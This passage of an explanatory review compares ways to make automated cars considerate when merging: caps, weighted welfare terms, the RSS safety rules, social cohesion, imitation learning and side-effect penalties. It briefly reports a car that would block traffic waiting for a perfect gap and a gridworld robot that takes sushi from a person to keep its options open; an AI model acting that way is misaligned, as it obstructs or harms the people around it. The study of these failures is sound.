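| Choice at λ = 0.2 | cut in close | cut in close |
| Choice at λ = 1 | large gap | cut in close |
| Choice with a cap of 1 | large gap | large gap |
| Values of λ that have the same effect as the cap | 0.25 to 3 | 1.25 to 3 |

Unlike a fixed weight, the cap protects the driver behind however urgent the car's trip is. But it can also increase the total loss, because the hurried car gives up 5 units by not cutting in and spares the driver only 4.

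A cap is easier to specify than a weight because it only has to be stated in units of the effect on the other person. Designers can decide that nobody should have to brake harder than 2 metres per second squared without weighing that braking against the passenger's time. The lane-change formula MOBIL contains such a limit alongside its politeness factor.

The baseline matters more under a cap than in a weighted sum, where a fixed baseline doesn't affect which plan is chosen. The cap $C_H - B \le I_{\max}$ is equivalent to $C_H \le B + I_{\max}$, so raising the baseline loosens the limit on $C_H$ by the same amount. Without a baseline, a driver stuck behind a slow truck might already be above the cap, and the robot car would have no permitted plan.

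Even with a baseline, a car may run out of permitted plans near the end of a ramp in dense traffic. Below the cap, it has no reason to be considerate and will impose a full unit of harm on someone to save itself 0.01. Added penalties avoid both problems. *Z-Merge* (2025), for example, penalises merging cars for lengthening queues on the highway or the ramp, and for getting stuck, with the penalty for getting stuck growing towards the end of the lane. These penalties lower the scores of some plans but never forbid all of them.

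### A learned cap on risk

In *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car to join a highway within a 70-metre merge zone. The car earned rewards for merging and for matching the speed of traffic. Penalties for collisions, risky behaviour and unexpected manoeuvres were counted separately from the rewards, and the car had to keep their expected total below a limit of 0.1 or less. The multiplier on the penalties, λ, rose during training whenever the car broke the limit.

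The team also built a shield, which simulates each action a few steps ahead and replaces it if it would cause a collision. After training in medium traffic, they tested each version 400 times in dense traffic:

| Version | Successful merges | Collisions | Average cost | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 94.5% | 1.0% | 0.44 | 11.59 s |
| Limit | 97.2% | 0.3% | 0.23 | 12.08 s |
| Limit and shield | 98.3% | 1.0% | 0.02 | 12.33 s |
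| Limit, shield and better value estimates | 99.0% | 0.3% | 0.02 | 11.87 s |
| PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with no limit | 99.5% | 0.3% | 0.01 | 12.36 s |

The limit roughly halved the average cost and slowed merging by half a second. But the average was still more than twice the highest limit the study allows, and even in the medium traffic used for training it was 0.13. A learned cap therefore sets a target but does not guarantee that the cost stays below it, and the shield accounted for most of the remaining reduction. PPO reached an equally low cost without either, though it learned more slowly. The collision rates amount to between one and four crashes in 400 runs, too few to rank the versions.

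The version without a limit apparently had no penalty for most of these costs in its reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether a limit works better than a weighted penalty on the same costs. The limit also applies to an average over many merges, so training produces one λ for all of them. The car can offset a dangerous merge with several easy ones, which doesn't help the driver in the dangerous one. λ varies with the situation only if each merge has its own limit.

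The limit also doesn't cap what other drivers lose, because their delay and discomfort aren't in the cost function. It depends on the traffic and on the user's appetite for risk, so a passenger who enjoys risk gets a looser limit, even though a collision would also involve someone else.

### Duties of care

A rule can protect people without any estimate of what they want. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out such rules for Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), puts into mathematics the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. It has five rules:

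- Do not hit anyone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid any accident that can be avoided without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum distance. The car behind, at speed $v_r$, must be able to stop in time if the car in front, at speed $v_f$, suddenly brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect:

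$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2\,b_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\text{front}}}\right]_+$$

Here ρ is the response time of the car behind, $a_{\text{acc}}$ is its maximum possible acceleration during that time, $b_{\text{rear}}$ is its minimum braking afterwards, and $b_{\text{front}}$ is the maximum braking of the car in front. The brackets $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ set negative results to zero.

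The safe distance depends heavily on these assumptions. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, with a response time of half a second and acceleration of at most 2 metres per second squared. If the front car brakes at no more than 6 metres per second squared and the rear car at no less than 5, the safe distance is 28 metres. With limits of 8 and 4, it is 58 metres. Both distances are far greater than the desired gap of 13.5 metres for Toghi and colleagues' simulated drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that stricter assumptions make driving extremely defensive, and they want regulators to help set the values. The trade-off between safety and traffic flow therefore remains, but a public body could settle it for all manufacturers.

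The model includes a proof that a car will not hit the car in front if it starts from a safe distance and brakes as required whenever the distance becomes unsafe. If all cars respond properly, there are no collisions. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the proof assumes the other vehicles act responsibly too. If one doesn't, the car must take evasive action, provided it can do so without breaking its duties towards anyone else.

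Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that testing cannot replace such a proof. Showing by driving alone that a car makes fatal errors less than once in a billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and a change to the software would mean starting again. A welfare term offers no comparable guarantee, since a large enough gain to the robot can outweigh it. Under the rules, the car also doesn't have to weigh one person against another, because it works out a separate limit for each vehicle and obeys the strictest one.

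But these duties cover avoiding collisions rather than being considerate. The paper considers defining carefulness as not affecting other road users, which would set a limit of zero on the burden a car may impose on them, and rejects this as over-cautious. A car that waited for a gap it could enter without disturbing anyone would block traffic. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) lists a sixth rule that a car should not wait forever for a perfect gap.

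Under the less cautious of the two sets of assumptions, RSS lets a car enter at 20 metres per second if it is at least 47 metres ahead of a driver travelling at 25. That driver then has to slow down by a fifth, even though the car has followed the rules. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with permission to drive assertively. A selfish planner will use that permission whenever it benefits. A planner with a welfare term can obey the same rules and still leave more room.

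Rules can also misjudge helpful behaviour. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that RSS may assign responsibility wrongly when a vehicle departs from its prescribed response in a way that benefits someone else.

### From the model to a standard

IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, drew partly on RSS, according to Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*. The standard sets the minimum assumptions that developers must make about what other road users may foreseeably do, according to *WG*, the IEEE working group's web page. It does not prescribe the RSS formula, cover errors in perception and prediction, or guarantee overall safety.

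IEEE (2026) reports that an amendment published in May extends the standard to more scenarios and kinds of road user. The group's voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) builds on the original model. The standard covers what a car should expect of other road users, so a manufacturer could follow it without giving any weight to those people's time or comfort.

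### Doing what everyone else does

Rules fail when a car doesn't know one that applies. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, propose that it should then look at the drivers around it, because if they are all doing the same thing, the car probably should too. They change the objective to

$$R = R_{\text{self}} - \beta \sum_i \sum_j \frac{d(\mu_{ij}, \psi_i)}{\sigma_{ij}^2}.$$

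Here $\psi_i$ is a feature of the car's planned movement, such as its change of position or direction. The feature has mean $\mu_{ij}$ and variance $\sigma_{ij}^2$ in group $j$, and $d$ measures how far the car departs from that mean. The three groups are cars that have passed through the same spot, cars in the same lane, and cars nearby on the road. This is also an added term, but it rewards conformity and does not estimate anyone's welfare.

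Dividing by the variance makes the car conform more strongly when the other cars are driving at similar speeds. If three cars are driving at 29, 30 and 31 metres per second, the variance is 1. If they were driving at 20, 30 and 40, the average would still be 30 but the variance would be 100, so the pull towards 30 would be a hundred times weaker.

Landolfi and Dragan simulated four scenes, each with and without the new term:

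| What the other cars did | Car without the term | Cohesive car |
|---|---|---|
| Swerved around a stalled car that the robot couldn't see | crashed | swerved |
| Moved over for an ambulance | stayed in its lane | moved over |
| Drove above the speed limit | kept to the limit | sped up |
| Left the highway | stayed on its route | took the wrong exit |

They then showed people videos of the scenes. The published statistics imply 12 participants in each of two studies. In the first, people rated the cohesive car as safer and were more willing to share the road with it. The second left out the crash, and 83% of participants (ten people) still preferred to ride in the cohesive car, while 91% (eleven people) preferred to share the road with it. Some called it "considerate". The samples were small, and the researchers chose the scenes, in nearly all of which the cohesive car did what the other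 drivers wanted.

The ambulance scene shows the main attraction of this method. The car made way for people whose needs it had no model of, because the drivers around it understood the situation. But the car will copy bad customs just as readily. If the cars ahead on a ramp all cut in close, a cohesive car has a reason to do the same, and if everyone speeds past a school, it will too. Children at the kerb affect its behaviour only if the other drivers take them into account. The method also gives the car no guidance on an empty ramp, because there are no other drivers to imitate.

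### Learning from recorded drivers

A driving model can learn from recordings of many people driving instead of following the cars nearby. In the simplest version, a neural network learns to give a high probability to whatever the human driver did in each recorded situation. If the drivers were courteous, the network can learn to be courteous too, without a term for courtesy in its objective.

How courteous the car becomes depends partly on how it uses the network's predictions. Suppose 80% of recorded drivers leave a large gap and 20% cut in close. A car that picks its actions with the same probabilities cuts in close in one merge out of five, like the people it learned from. A car that always picks the most probable action never does, so it is more considerate than they were. But if 60% of the recorded drivers had cut in close, this car would do so every time.

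The network also learns what drivers did without learning why, so it may not reproduce their courtesy in situations missing from the recordings. The language models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only partly matched human merging, which gives some reason to doubt that it would, but a model trained on driving data might do better.

A common test for driving models measures how far the planned path is from the human one, which is a poor measure of courtesy. A car that ends up a metre too close to the driver behind has the same error as one that leaves a metre too much. To find out whether a model has learned courtesy, researchers would have to put it and human drivers through the same merges, with people reacting to them, and compare how much braking and delay each causes. If the model did badly, designers would have no λ to raise, so they would have to choose different recordings or train it further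 with a reward, which could contain a welfare term.

### Penalising side effects

Some designers try to avoid harm without modelling other people at all. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward a robot for staying able to do whatever task it might get next. A robot that breaks a vase can no longer put flowers in it. The added reward is proportional to

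$$\beta \sum_i F(i)\,\gamma^{N_i(s)},$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the robot would need to complete it from state $s$, and γ is slightly less than 1, so that slower completion counts for less.

In one of their gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person, who eats it. No later task involving that sushi will then be possible, so the robot takes it off the belt. To prevent this, the team compares the robot's situation with a baseline in which it has done nothing since the start. The robot gets credit for a future task only to the extent that it could also have completed the task from the baseline. The table shows what happened in three of the worlds when the program calculated the added reward exactly:

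| Added reward | Took the sushi | Broke a vase | Pushed a box into a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | yes | yes |
| For being able to return to the start | no | no | yes |
| For future tasks | yes | no | no |
| For future tasks, with the baseline | no | no | no |

A learned approximation, which the team needed for larger worlds, was less reliable. Even with the baseline, it broke the vase in about 12% of episodes.

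This method protects other people only where their interests coincide with the robot's own abilities. A robot that leaves a box at the foot of a staircase loses almost nothing, because it can move the box again later, but someone who can't lift the box can no longer go upstairs. *Be Considerate* avoids this by accounting for what other people will be able to do.

On a highway, a car's interests hardly overlap with those of other drivers. After cutting in, the car can still go wherever it could have gone before, and the other driver's braking and fright don't reduce its options. Without the baseline, cutting in even earns more reward, since it puts the car closer to its later destinations. Adding the baseline removes the credit for being ahead but doesn't penalise the car for what the other driver lost.

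One finding from Krakovna and colleagues is still useful for welfare terms. They describe a robot that opens a door to go to the shop, after which the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door. If the baseline is reset at every step, the broken vase soon counts as what would have happened anyway, so the robot has no reason to go back and close the door. It does have a reason if the baseline is fixed at the start. The "carrying on as before" baseline of Sun and colleagues has the same flaw once a car has begun to cut in, and fixing the baseline at the start of the encounter would remove it. Designers would still have to define doing nothing for a car at highway speed, and Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of baseline open.

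### Combining the methods

Because these methods fail in different ways, a planner can use several at once. Rules can exclude plans that risk a collision, a cap can exclude those that treat anyone very badly, and a weighted sum can choose among the rest. In the worked merge, combining a cap of 1 with λ = 1 stops the hurried car from cutting in close, which the weight alone would not do. Suppose instead that the unhurried car loses only 3.5 by merging behind, rather than 6. The cap alone would let it leave the large gap and impose a loss of 1 on the driver, but adding the weight makes it merge behind.

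Geisslinger and colleagues' planner is already a hybrid of this kind. It combines a weighted sum with a limit on risk, which it relaxes if no plan can meet the limit. Li and colleagues likewise combine a reward, a limit and a shield.

These studies mostly compare versions of one method. Krakovna and colleagues compare ways of penalising side effects, and Landolfi and Dragan compare a car with and without cohesion. Li and colleagues come closest to testing a cap against an ordinary reward, but their cap covers risk rather than courtesy. A fair comparison would use the same predictions of other drivers for a welfare term, a cap and a set of rules, adjust each so that the car merges equally fast, and measure how much the drivers behind have to brake and how long they are delayed.
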